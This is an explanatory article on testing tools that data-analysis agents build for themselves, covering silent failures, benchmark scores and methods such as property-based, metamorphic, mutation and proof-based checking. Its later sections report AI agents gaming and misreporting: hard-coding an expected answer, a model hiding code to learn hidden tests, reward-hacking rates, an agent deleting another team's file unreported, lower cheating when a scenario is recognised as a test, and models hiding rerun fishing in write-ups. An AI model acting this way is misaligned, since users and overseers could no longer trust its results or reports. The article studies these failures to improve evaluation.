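Retries also helped, but the error messages didn't lead to more correct answers. The model got a retry only if its program failed a safety check, crashed or produced output in the wrong form, so a plausible wrong number never triggered one. With retries and error messages, every program eventually ran, and all 21 remaining failures were silent. Repairs in Tool-Genesis likewise did more to get servers running than to make their tools correct.

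These studies suggest that most failures in this kind of work raise no exception, and that the share of such failures rises as agents get better at fixing crashes. They don't give a general rate, because the figure depends on the tasks and the definition of failure.

### Current scores for data-analysis agents

*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the sales job than most benchmarks, because the agent has to find, clean and combine files. It has 104 tasks over about 1,700 files from fields such as astronomy, law and wildfire prevention. The table compares the paper's results with newer ones from Yan and colleagues. It also gives scores from *DABstep* (2025) and Ye on the hard questions in DABStep.

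| Benchmark | Agent | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | smolagents Deep Research | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8% |
| KramaBench | DA-Agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.0% |
| KramaBench | RADAR | GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% |
| KramaBench | Nine data-science practitioners | – | 76.8% |
| DABStep, hard | Best agent in the original paper | o4-mini | 14.6% |
| DABStep, hard | Agent with the database structure only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% |
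| DABStep, hard | Agent with the manual in its prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% |
| DABStep, hard | Agent that looks up definitions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.4% |

On KramaBench, the best agents are now close to the human score, including the one with purpose-built tools from Yang and colleagues. Ye's DABStep scores are probably a few points too high, because the official answers are secret and Ye had to reconstruct them.

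Some systems have done much better on DABStep with tools prepared in advance. Ye reports that the top validated entry scored 89.95% on the hard questions, and that its developers checked candidate helper functions against the benchmark's correct answers. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent whose main tool grew from 5 KB of database code to a 53 KB Python program with 14 modes. The agent got 286 of 300 questions right on the pool used to develop it.

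These results show that a well-tuned tool can be very accurate on a narrow set of questions. DABStep suits this approach because, as Ye found, 27 question types make up three quarters of the benchmark. `load_export()` was not tuned this way because nobody had a set of correct regional totals to use. Adyen and Hugging Face, who run DABStep, have closed the validated leaderboard to new entries and are preparing a second version.

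The databases that Ma and colleagues corrupted were harder for general-purpose agents. The best of three agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 57% of the time. About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and few came from choosing the wrong data. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, however, choosing the wrong data was the most common silent error. The two teams sorted errors differently, which may explain the discrepancy. For example, filtering for the wrong year could count as a bad plan in one scheme and as wrong data in the other.

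*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports 94.7% on the benchmark by Ma and colleagues for a specialised system, compared with 55.5% for a reference agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Judging by the number of attempts, these scores appear to come from a smaller version of the benchmark, with 54 questions instead of 104.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% of 201 questions correctly in Brown (2026), *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*. ClickHouse, a database company, ran the test on its own data warehouse, so the score may not be the same on other companies' data.

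### Requests with more than one defensible answer

Some answers that benchmarks mark as wrong are not caused by coding errors. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) uses the term "coding error" only when the agent has understood the task and planned the right analysis but written the wrong code, for example by joining two tables on the wrong column. The lost refund fits this definition because the function's description says refunds will appear as negative amounts, but the code does not produce them.

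The sale with a blank territory is different because the agent could reasonably list it as "unassigned", work out the region from the customer's address, or leave it out and say so. A finance department might prefer any of these, and the user never said which. The agent can still be at fault if it drops the sale without mentioning it, because then the user doesn't know there was a choice.

In an earlier run of the benchmark in Necula's study, the instructions accidentally didn't say how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to write units as codes or in words. Programs that wrote `CP_MEUR` where the answer key had "million euro" failed, even if every figure was right. With retries and error messages, Sonnet 5 scored 23.4 points lower under these instructions than under complete ones.

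An agent could ask the user for clarification, but many benchmarks have no user to ask. Lai and colleagues found that 24% of failures on KramaBench came from agents assuming that a user would clarify the task.

Even a fairly precise question can leave room for conflicting answers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but let the agents decide how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to use. The agents ran on four models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another agent audited all 4,946 runs and accepted 3,303 (67%).

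The accepted runs still disagreed, for example, about whether people who watch more TV news have a closer match between their political label and their views on policy. Some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Human researchers disagree in much the same way. In an earlier study that Bertran and colleagues cite, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

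Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told to be sceptical and agents told to find as much support as possible. Ordinary users are unlikely to cause such large differences, because the instructions to find support openly encouraged agents to search for favourable results. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

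The auditor was also a language model, so some of the accepted analyses may contain errors that it missed. But analyses can disagree even when none of them contains an error. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the way a program sorts tied records can change which one comes first. In the sales job, if two versions of an invoice have the same date and the code keeps only the first, the total could depend on the sorting method. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from the runs by Bertran and colleagues fell outside their list of expected choices, so a user who tried to specify every choice in advance would probably miss some.

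Running a job several times and comparing the answers can reveal choices like these, but it is a poor way to find errors that every run shares. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents got wrong without any sign of failure. Across five runs, the same model tended to write nearly the same wrong fix. If an agent converts the sales amounts with `errors="coerce"` every time, all five runs will give the same wrong figure for North's revenue, 1,700.

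## How can an evaluator test whether a tool does what was asked?

To find an error that every run shares, an evaluator needs an independent way to tell what the output should be. Software testers call this an oracle. It could be an answer worked out by hand, a second program, or a rule that every correct output satisfies. The testing methods below differ mainly in the oracle they need and how many inputs they can check with it.

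The examples use the text file with amounts of 500.00, 1,200.00 and (120.00) and the version of `load_export()` that strips commas. The correct total is 1,580, but the function's table adds up to 1,700.

### Examples, boundaries and references

An example-based unit test runs the function on one input and compares the result with an answer that the evaluator has worked out:

```python
def test_bracketed_refund(tmp_path):
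    file = tmp_path / "march.csv"
    file.write_text("region;amount\n"
                    "North;500.00\n"
                    "North;1,200.00\n"
                    "North;(120.00)\n")
    assert load_export(file)["amount"].sum() == 1580
```

`load_export()` fails this test. The test is short because the function takes one simple argument and anyone can check the sum. In *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use simple arguments as one criterion for choosing between tools, along with ease of debugging and steady performance across inputs.

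With three ordinary sales in the file, though, the function would have passed.

Boundary tests use inputs at the limits of what the function should accept, such as a file with no rows or a month with more refunds than sales. Invalid-input tests use entries that make no sense, such as "pending" in place of an amount, and check that the function reports a problem. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right total for these invalid files, because the function shouldn't return one.

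`load_export()` fails that kind of test too, because it turns "pending" into a missing value without a warning. The obvious fix is to remove `errors="coerce"`, which would also make the bracketed refund stop the job with an error. A test with a nonsense amount can therefore expose the refund bug even if nobody has thought of brackets. But "n/a" would stop the job as well, so the evaluator has to decide which unreadable entries are harmless. A function that drops "pending" without a warning could still score well on EvolveTool-Bench's robustness measure, which counts only crashes.

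If a second program does the same job, the evaluator can run both on many inputs and look for differences, without working out the correct answers. Tool-Genesis has the original servers to compare with. The sales job has no such program, but the company's accounts may include a monthly revenue figure. Comparing the function's totals with that figure would expose the missing refunds. Another agent could write a second version of the function, but it might make the same mistake.

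A reference solution can also be wrong. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems, each with a reference solution. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) ran those solutions on an extended version with about 80 times as many tests, and 21 of the solutions failed. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found a reference solution in another benchmark that had the same defect as the program it was supposed to check.

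### Rules that every output should obey

A property-based test checks results against a general rule instead of individual expected answers, and it generates the inputs automatically. Tanaka and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. The testing software generates lists of whole numbers, and the test sorts each list and checks that the function's result equals the last item.

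Such a test needs a property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, point out. For `load_export()`, the generator could invent some amounts and write them to a file. The function's total should then equal the sum of the invented amounts:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(-10**6, 10**6), min_size=1))
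def test_total(amounts):
    file = write_export(amounts)    # the evaluator's own helper
    assert load_export(file)["amount"].sum() == sum(amounts)
```

This test finds the bug almost at once if `write_export()` writes a refund as `(120)`, but misses it on thousands of files if `write_export()` writes `-120`.

The evaluator can also check a property on the real exports, even though nobody knows the right totals for them. For example, every amount that isn't blank in the file should be a number in the table. Checking this takes a line or two of code and flags every bracketed refund, along with harmless entries such as "n/a". It may be the most useful test for the sales job, although it would miss an amount that the function reads as the wrong number.

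Language models can write both example-based and property-based tests, and each kind finds some bugs that the other misses. Tanaka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, write both kinds for 16 of the faulty HumanEval solutions. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. The researchers had first thrown out tests with wrong expected answers or false properties, which is harder to do when a tool's correct behaviour is uncertain.

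Earlier models often wrote properties that were false or trivial, according to a study described in the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). One trivial property is that a function returns the right type of value, which `load_export()` would pass. Results with newer models are better. Naziri and colleagues tested ten programs, such as databases and compilers, using two systems that write property-based tests and run on models including Opus 5. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136.

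### Changing the input and watching the output

A metamorphic test doesn't require the right answer for any file. The evaluator changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. Here are five such tests on the file with the bracketed refund, for which `load_export()` gives 1,700:

| Change to the file | What should happen to the total | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
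| Shuffle the rows | Stays the same | 1,700 | Pass |
| Put the sales in one file and the refund in another, then add the two totals | Stays the same | 1,700 + 0 = 1,700 | Pass |
| Repeat every row | Doubles | 3,400 | Pass |
| Add a refund written as −50.00 | Falls by 50 | 1,650 | Pass |
| Add a refund written as (50.00) | Falls by 50 | 1,700 | Fail |

The faulty total is still a sum, but over too few rows, so it passes any test of a property that all sums share. Splitting the file would catch a function that skipped the first row of every file, but not one that ignores the same refund wherever it appears.

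Adding a refund works as a test only if the evaluator writes the amount in brackets, as the file does. Someone who doesn't know about the brackets would probably type a minus sign, and the function would pass despite the bug. The evaluator can avoid this problem by deleting the rows one at a time and checking that the total changes each time. Deleting the bracketed row leaves the total at 1,700, which exposes the bug even if the evaluator doesn't know the notation. Rows with a zero or blank amount would cause false alarms.

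Kothari's ArrivalBench relies on a metamorphic test too, since the final table has to stay the same however the records arrive.

### After an edit

Suppose the company changes its sales software again, and the new exports write 500.00 as `500,00`. `load_export()` strips the comma and reads 50,000. The agent notices and edits the function to turn commas into decimal points. That fixes the new files, but `1,200.00` in the old ones becomes `1.200.00`, which isn't a number, so the function now drops a sale it used to read correctly.

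A regression test guards against this. The evaluator keeps the earlier tests and runs them again after every edit. This takes very little work once the tests exist, but it only protects behaviour that some test already covers. It can also preserve a bug if the evaluator takes the common shortcut of saving the function's current output as the expected answer. For the example file, the saved total would be 1,700, and the test would fail when someone fixed the refund.

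Models may be good at writing regression tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python projects, while human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human tests were general-purpose, while the model received relevant context from the project. Bugs that reach users have usually already been missed by the project's own tests, which probably explains some of the low human score.

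### Testing the tests

All of these methods depend on good tests, and evaluators can check theirs with mutation testing. The evaluator makes small deliberate changes to the tool, called mutants, and counts how many cause at least one test to fail.

Suppose the only test of `load_export()` is a file with one sale of 500.00. If the evaluator removes the step that strips commas, the test still passes, so the tests need an amount with a comma. Changing `errors="coerce"` to `errors="raise"` also goes undetected until a test includes an unreadable entry. Making such changes is more informative than measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. One text file and one workbook would run every line of `load_export()`, even if the tests never checked an amount. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* reports that a system at Meta uses mutation scores instead of coverage to guide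 a model as it writes tests.

Mutation testing alters existing code, so it is poor at revealing missing code. If the evaluator added a test with a comma and another in which "n/a" becomes a missing value, the tests would catch both of the mutants above, but the function would still lose the refund.

Mutation testing, which runs tests on deliberately altered copies of a program, catches tests that check nothing. Such tests turn up even in widely used benchmarks. Farrag audited a released version of Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which pairs 533 correct programs with 533 buggy ones. Each test defined a function containing three checks but never called it, so any program that loaded would pass. All 533 correct programs passed, and so did 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, no buggy program passed, and 26 of the supposedly correct ones failed. One round of mutation testing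 would have revealed the problem, since no mutant that loaded could have failed.

### What passing tests can prove

If a tool passes every test, how often might it still fail? Let $p$ be the share of real cases in which it gives a wrong result. If the evaluator draws $n$ cases independently from the ones the tool will face, the chance that all of them pass is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

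$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A tool with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

| Cases, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Passing five checks is weak evidence that a tool works. If someone checks five of the 40 sales exports at random by hand and finds no mistakes, as many as 17 of the 40 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. EvolveTool-Bench typically has 11 hidden inputs per tool, so even a perfect score there would be compatible with a fairly high failure rate. When a tool passes all $n$ checks and $n$ is large, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$.

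The calculation is valid only if the test cases are representative of the files in the actual job. Suppose 24 of the 40 exports are text files with bracketed refunds, which the function gets wrong, and the other 16 are Excel workbooks. An evaluator who tests 200 workbooks from the company's archive, and no text files, will see no failures. The 1.5% bound then applies only to workbooks, and the function still gets 60% of the files in the job wrong. Likewise, passing on 3,000 generated files gives a bound of 0.1%, but only for files like the ones the generator writes.

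Cases can also be less independent than they look. If each file uses one format for its amounts, then 200 rows from five files are closer to five cases than to 200, and the bound is closer to 45% than to 1.5%. If an agent edits its tool until 200 tests pass, those tests no longer count as a fresh sample, because they have shaped the tool. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) examines how tests of bug fixes become less independent when the fixer can see them, gets repeated feedback from them, or encountered them in training.

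Boundary and invalid inputs are good at finding bugs because they are unusual, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how often a tool fails in ordinary use. An evaluator who wants both to find bugs and to estimate the failure rate needs a set of unusual cases and a separate random sample of real ones.

Coding benchmarks show how much weak tests can miss. SWE-ABS is a set of stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the stronger tests reject 18.6% of the fixes that passed the original ones (2,682 of 14,446).

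### Language models as judges

An evaluator can ask a language model to read the request and the code and decide whether they match, instead of running tests. This needs no expected answers or generator, and a good judge might notice that `load_export()` is supposed to return refunds as negative numbers but has no code for brackets.

Older models were much too strict as code reviewers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and buggy versions of short Python programs. On average, the models rejected 42% of the correct programs when they only had to answer yes or no, and 61% when they also had to explain and fix any problem.

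Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the same scoring, they rejected 15% and 20% of the correct programs. Many of those rejections were right, because the programs had defects that the benchmark's tests had missed. With corrected labels, and with Java versions of some programs included, the judges rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also wrote a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. The corrected figures may slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, since Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that a judge had rejected.

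Judges do far worse on bugs that tests have already missed. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 fixes that agents had written for Django, a large Python project. All 90 passed the original SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and the researchers' corrections to some labels. The judges could read the whole project and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong fixes they accepted.

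| Judge | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The judges raised false alarms much less often, rejecting a correct fix in 27 of 315 reviews across all settings. A review by Opus at high effort would therefore still be worth having. About 17% of the Django fixes that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones, and the review would lower that share to 8 or 9% among accepted fixes. Opus reviews cost about nine cents on average.

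The study labels 55 fixes as wrong, but 32 of those labels are doubtful because the bug report may not have asked for the behaviour that the stronger test checks. A judge that accepted one of those 32 fixes could have been right. Without them, the data no longer show that high effort catches more wrong fixes than low effort.

Still, the choice of programs probably explains much of the large contrast with Farrag's 1%. Farrag's buggy programs are short and have planted defects that the tests expose, whereas Shen and colleagues chose fixes that look right and pass tests. `load_export()` is also short, but its bug is more like those in the Django fixes, because the code runs properly and the mistake shows up only with a certain kind of input.

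A judge's error rate also depends on which agent wrote the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess fixes from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, most of them running different models. The judges accepted failed fixes more often from more capable agents, even on the same problems, possibly because stronger models write more convincing mistakes.

An obvious remedy is to measure the judge's errors on one agent's work and correct for them later. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of good tools and a share $b$ of bad ones, and it accepts a share $q$ overall, then the corrected estimate of the share of good tools is

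$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on an older agent can make the estimate worse. Suppose the judge accepted 90% of the old agent's good tools and 20% of its bad ones. A new agent writes more convincing code, so the judge accepts 40% of its bad tools and still accepts 90% of its good ones. If 60% of the new agent's tools are good, the judge accepts 70% of all its tools (54% that are good and 16% that are bad). Correcting with the old error rates gives (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 71%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 70%. On SWE-bench, Li found that this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of the current agent's work instead.

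An agent that acts on a judge's verdict can also damage a working tool. Farrag's judges proposed 121 fixes for correct programs they had rejected, and 35 of those fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Running regression tests after each proposed fix would catch most of that damage.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input, whereas tests check only some. Someone states a property of the program in a precise logical language, a person or a model writes a proof, and a proof checker verifies every step, which gives a guarantee that a model judge can't. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

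Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random data and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The project took a few weeks.

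This is far stronger than passing random tests, because the bound on the failure rate stays above zero however large $n$ is. But the proofs cover only the properties that the project stated, for programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so the libraries could still have other bugs. Even with such a proof, `load_export()` could return 1,700, because returning a wrong total counts as exiting normally.

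A program can also have bugs in code that its proof doesn't cover. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. The blogger kirancodes then had a Claude agent run more than 105 million random tests on it (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but they did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which every proof about those programs assumes works correctly. A proof about `load_export()` would likewise have to cover pandas or assume that it works as documented.

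A program can also pass a proof checker when nobody has stated a useful property to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They used an existing method whose example prompt included no formal requirement for a function's result. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no such requirement, so it had checked matters such as whether they would finish, but not whether their answers were right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a requirement tied to a separately stated specification.

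Requiring a specification helps, but the specification can be too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires the result to be zero or more. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it. Their system requires every program to refer to a stated specification, yet 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% did on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, though some failures may come from translating the programs into another language or from faulty tests.

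As models get better at writing proofs, more of the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point from experience at a company that sells verification, and Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes that nobody can verify a property without first having one. For `load_export()`, the evaluator could state that every amount in brackets becomes a negative number, but anyone who thinks to write that has already found the bug. An evaluator who doesn't know about the bug could still state a broader property, that every amount that isn't blank becomes a number, and an attempt to prove it would fail on the bracketed refund. However, this property would still allow the function to read `500,00` as 50,000. A proof also can't determine what the function should do with a sale whose territory is blank, because only the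 user can decide that.

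## Can an agent's own tests and reports be trusted?

In the sales job, probably nobody but the agent will test `load_export()`. The agent gives the user the totals and might report that all 40 files loaded and every test passed. Both statements could be true even if North's revenue is wrong.

### Tests that share the tool's mistake

Suppose the agent notices `(120.00)` in a text file and takes the brackets to mean a payment that hasn't arrived yet. It decides to leave such amounts out, and writes a test to make sure that the function does so:

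```python
def test_unpaid_amounts(tmp_path):
    file = tmp_path / "march.csv"
    file.write_text("region;amount\n"
                    "North;500.00\n"
                    "North;(120.00)\n")    # brackets: not yet paid
    assert load_export(file)["amount"].sum() == 500
```

`load_export()` passes the test, but a function that handled refunds properly would fail it, because the correct total is 380. If someone later fixed the refund handling, the agent might see the failing test and undo the fix.

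The expected answer in this test comes from the same misreading as the code, so more tests of the same kind would pass too. If the agent had understood the brackets but made a mistake in the code that converts them, the test would fail, because it would expect 380 and the function would return something else.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 tools, 60 are correct, 20 contain slips and 20 rest on a misreading. The agent's tests catch every slip but no misreadings, and the correct tools all pass. So 80 tools pass, and 60 of those, or 75%, are correct. In general, if a share $c$ of the tools is correct and a share $m$ of the faulty ones rests on misreadings that the agent's tests never catch, the share of passing tools that are correct is at most

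$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,m}$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $m = 0.5$, 75% of the passing tools are correct, however many tests the agent writes. Out of 100 tools, independent tests that caught 80% of both kinds of fault would let through only eight faulty ones, and 88% of the passing tools would be correct.

A researcher could measure $m$ by running each tool against its own tests and an independent set, then examining the tools that pass only their own. Indirect evidence suggests that $m$ isn't small. *Confident and Wrong* found that a model tends to repeat nearly the same wrong fix from run to run. A model that misreads a task the same way five times could easily misread it that way again when it writes the test.

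An agent can write a good test of its own tool if the expected answer comes from a source other than the agent. In LATM, GPT-4 wrote both the functions and their unit tests, but it based the tests on solved examples, so a function based on a misreading of the question would usually have failed them. The user with the sales exports could supply one month's total from the company's accounts as the expected answer.

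A second agent could also write the tests from the user's request and the raw files, without seeing the function or the first agent's notes. It then can't pick up the misreading from those notes, but it may misread the brackets in the same way if it runs on the same model. It takes less work to have the agent list the assumptions behind its tests. Someone in the finance department could correct an assumption like "brackets mean not yet paid" in a few seconds.

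### What running the code can reveal

Running the code catches many faults that rereading it would miss, because what happens doesn't depend on what the agent believes. If the agent thinks a column is called "Amount" and the file calls it "Value", the program stops with an error. Here is what the agent would learn by running various faulty versions of the sales code:

| Fault | What the agent sees | Does it find the fault? |
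|---|---|---|
| Wrong column name | An error naming the missing column | Almost always |
| A search that takes too long | A timeout | Almost always |
| A merge that pairs every row with every other row | A table with far too many rows | If it checks the size |
| Large sales lost because of commas | A total that looks too low | If it has a rough idea of the total |
| Refunds lost because of brackets | A plausible total | Rarely |
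| A sale with a blank territory left out | A plausible total | Rarely |
| A sale that next month's file will repeat | The correct total | No, because nothing has gone wrong yet |

The agent can repair the faults it finds. If it repairs all 20 slips in the example above, the number of correct tools rises from 60 to 80 out of 100. But all 100 now pass, so a pass no longer helps the user tell a correct tool from a faulty one.

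Necula's experiment with Eurostat data had similar results. Retries with error messages led to many more correct answers, but every remaining failure was silent. Self-repair is therefore well worth having, but a clean run after several repairs is only weak evidence that a tool is free of the faults in the lower half of the table.

### Fitting a tool to its test

Suppose the user does supply a correct total, 1,580 for the March file with amounts of 500.00, 1,200.00 and (120.00). The function returns 1,700. The agent could work out what the brackets mean, or it could add two lines at the top of the function:

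```python
if path.name == "march.csv":
    return pd.DataFrame({"region": ["North"], "amount": [1580]})
```

The test now passes, and the other 39 files are no better off.

A stored answer is easy to spot if anyone reads the code. Other fitted versions look more like real work. The agent might notice that the total is 120 too high and subtract 120 from every text file. Or it might try to handle the brackets, but write a pattern that matches only amounts with three digits before the decimal point, because its only example has three. All of these versions pass on March. The table also shows their results on a second text file, which has a sale of 900.00 and a refund of (85.00).

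| Version | March (correct total 1,580) | Second file (correct total 815) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer for March | 1,580 | 900 |
| Subtracts 120 from every text file | 1,580 | 780 |
| Recognises only three-digit refunds | 1,580 | 900 |
| Handles all bracketed amounts | 1,580 | 815 |

A held-out test on the second file exposes all three faulty versions, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the agent meant to cheat. SMITH's training uses the same idea, scoring each tool on 16 questions the builder never saw.

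The held-out answers have to be kept where the agent can't access them. If the user leaves a spreadsheet with all 40 correct totals in the same folder, the tool can copy them, and it will fail next month when there is no such spreadsheet. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test using information that the evaluator didn't intend it to use and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting.

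Hiding the tests in another folder may not stop an agent from learning what is in them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any public model it had evaluated using the same scaffold.

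A self-built tool may also be able to read the hidden tests if it runs alongside them. An evaluator can prevent this by giving the tool only the input file and using a separate program to compare its output with the correct answer.

### How often agents cheat

An agent is more likely to fit its work to a test if passing is all that counts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved 20,111 agents using six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

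Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid's agents shared their submissions rather than a library of tools, but agents that share a library also read each other's code. If one of them saves a tool that contains a stored answer, others may learn from it to do the same. Deleting the tool is probably safer than keeping it with a warning.

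Cheating rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Seven of the 20 models show the range:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
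| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

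The figures cover agent tasks in general, so they are not rates of cheating on tests of self-built tools. They also don't cover honest mistakes, such as misreading brackets as "not yet paid". The order of the best models is uncertain, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Low cheating rates in tests may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, chose a scenario in which Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat and added a line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single scenario, but if the effect is general, Fable 5.2 could cheat more often in everyday work than in tests it recognises.

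On the full benchmark that peralice was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but the two models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. METR notes that prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate measured in one setting is therefore hard to apply to a different job.

There is some disagreement about GPT-6.2 Astra as well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as very good at aiming for what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't contradict the 0.8% figure, because a model can learn to please a grader without breaking any rule. Such a tendency matters when a language model judges a self-built tool, because the code may look more correct than it is.

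### What agents leave out of their reports

Even if the user never opens the code, the agent's final message could give a fair account of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of this kind of honesty on a much bigger job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. The benchmark for success was a method that human researchers had published and the models had not seen.

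After Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and left out improvements outside the task, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look good. Their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

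The arithmetic of fishing is simple. Suppose a useless method leaves the average score at 70, and individual runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will average

$$70 + 1.54 \times 2 \approx 73.1$$

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a method look better than it is. Similarly, if an agent writes ten versions of a tool, keeps the one that scores best on a noisy test and reports that score, the score may be high partly through luck. Testing the chosen version once more on fresh cases removes this bias.

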